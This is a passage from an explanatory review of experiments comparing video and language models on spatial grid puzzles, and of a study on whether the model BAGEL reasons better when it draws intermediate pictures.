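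All the tasks use grids of coloured or numbered cells. The language model received each grid as text and had to write the solution. For the video model, the team turned each example into a short clip that shows the problem in the first half and the solution in the second. To solve a new problem, the video model generated a clip from the first frame, and the team read the answer from the last frame.

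The main test was ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which a solver has to work out a rule from two to five examples and apply it to a new grid. With two attempts at each puzzle, the video model solved 16.75 per cent and the language model 8 per cent. (Much stronger models now solve nearly all such puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* gives that model 97.5 per cent on the first version of the benchmark.)

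The team tested other tasks as well:

- **Games.** The video model did better at two sizes of Sudoku, at the number puzzle Hitori and at Connect 4. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because people have written so much about chess.
- **Routes.** After 100 examples, the video model connected two points on a grid with an unbroken path in 87 per cent of cases, and the language model in 20.5 per cent. After 3,000 examples, the figures were 99 and 79.5 per cent. The video model also adapted faster from small mazes to larger ones.
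- **Cellular automata.** On automata with a single row of cells, neither model was consistently better. On two-dimensional ones, such as variants of Conway's Game of Life, the video model needed far fewer examples.

This pattern suggests that the format explains much of the difference. Writing a grid as text separates cells that touch vertically, while video keeps them together. bGPT had a similar problem when it read pictures as one long line. The two models were about equally good at one-dimensional automata, where this problem doesn't arise.

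CogVideoX1.5 was trained on text as well as video, because it learned to generate clips from written descriptions, although it received the same neutral text for every puzzle. The models compared also differ in architecture and earlier training. The results are good evidence that a pretrained video model can adapt quickly to spatial problems. They don't show that it has learned more physics than a text model, because Sudoku and mazes don't involve mass or speed.

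### Drawing pictures while reasoning

A model trained on both text and images may also reason better if it can draw. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, tested this with BAGEL, an openly available model that produces both text and images. They trained it to solve problems in up to three ways: reasoning in words without stating the full situation at each step, writing the situation as coordinates or a table of symbols, and drawing it.

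Drawing helped with five of the seven tasks:

- working out the pattern of holes in a folded and punched sheet of paper after unfolding it;
- keeping track of objects in a scene while instructions add, remove or change them;
- predicting which hole a ball will enter after bouncing off walls;
- counting the coloured cubes that are visible from an unseen side of a stack;
- judging where things are in a real room from several photographs.

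It gave no clear advantage in mazes or in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

With paper folding, the model that drew pictures did as well as the one that described the situation in writing, after training on less than a quarter as many examples. With the cubes, the team checked the intermediate views as well as the answers, comparing only their shapes and ignoring the colours. More than half of the drawn views were right, but hardly any of the written ones were, even though about half the problems required only the mirror image of a view the model already had.

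Wu and colleagues explain the exceptions with an upper limit on how much a picture can help. Let I(a; b) be the number of bits that a provides about b. Under their assumptions, the pictures can reduce the uncertainty about the next step of reasoning by at most the smaller of two amounts:

I(pictures; situation) and I(next step; situation and earlier steps)

A picture may contain a lot of detail, but the detail doesn't help if the next step doesn't depend on it. A position in a 5-by-5 maze takes fewer than 5 bits to specify, so a model can easily track it without drawing. Each generated picture can also contain errors, which add to those in the reasoning.

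Researchers tested whether BAGEL tracks its position in a maze by masking all the coordinates in its written reasoning and training probes to recover them from its activations. The probes had some success on the original model and were almost perfect after BAGEL had trained on mazes. Like Othello-GPT, BAGEL tracked a state that it never had to write down.

To check whether BAGEL was simply bad at reasoning in words, the team also trained Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images but can't draw them, on the same written solutions. It did about as well as BAGEL without drawing. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improved both kinds of reasoning but didn't close the gap.

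The bouncing ball is the only one of the seven tasks that involves the laws of motion, and the law is very simple. The ball moves at constant speed, and at each wall the part of its velocity that points into the wall reverses. The team did not include a version in which the model wrote the ball's coordinates, because they considered this too difficult for it. The drawn solutions in the training data showed the ball's path, while the written ones left out its exact position, so some of the advantage may come from this additional guidance.

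Wu and colleagues believe pictures work better partly because the model has learned from internet video how objects look as they turn. Their experiments don't test this, since the same pretrained model produced both the drawings and the written solutions. To test it, they would have to repeat the cube task with a copy of BAGEL trained on still images but no video.
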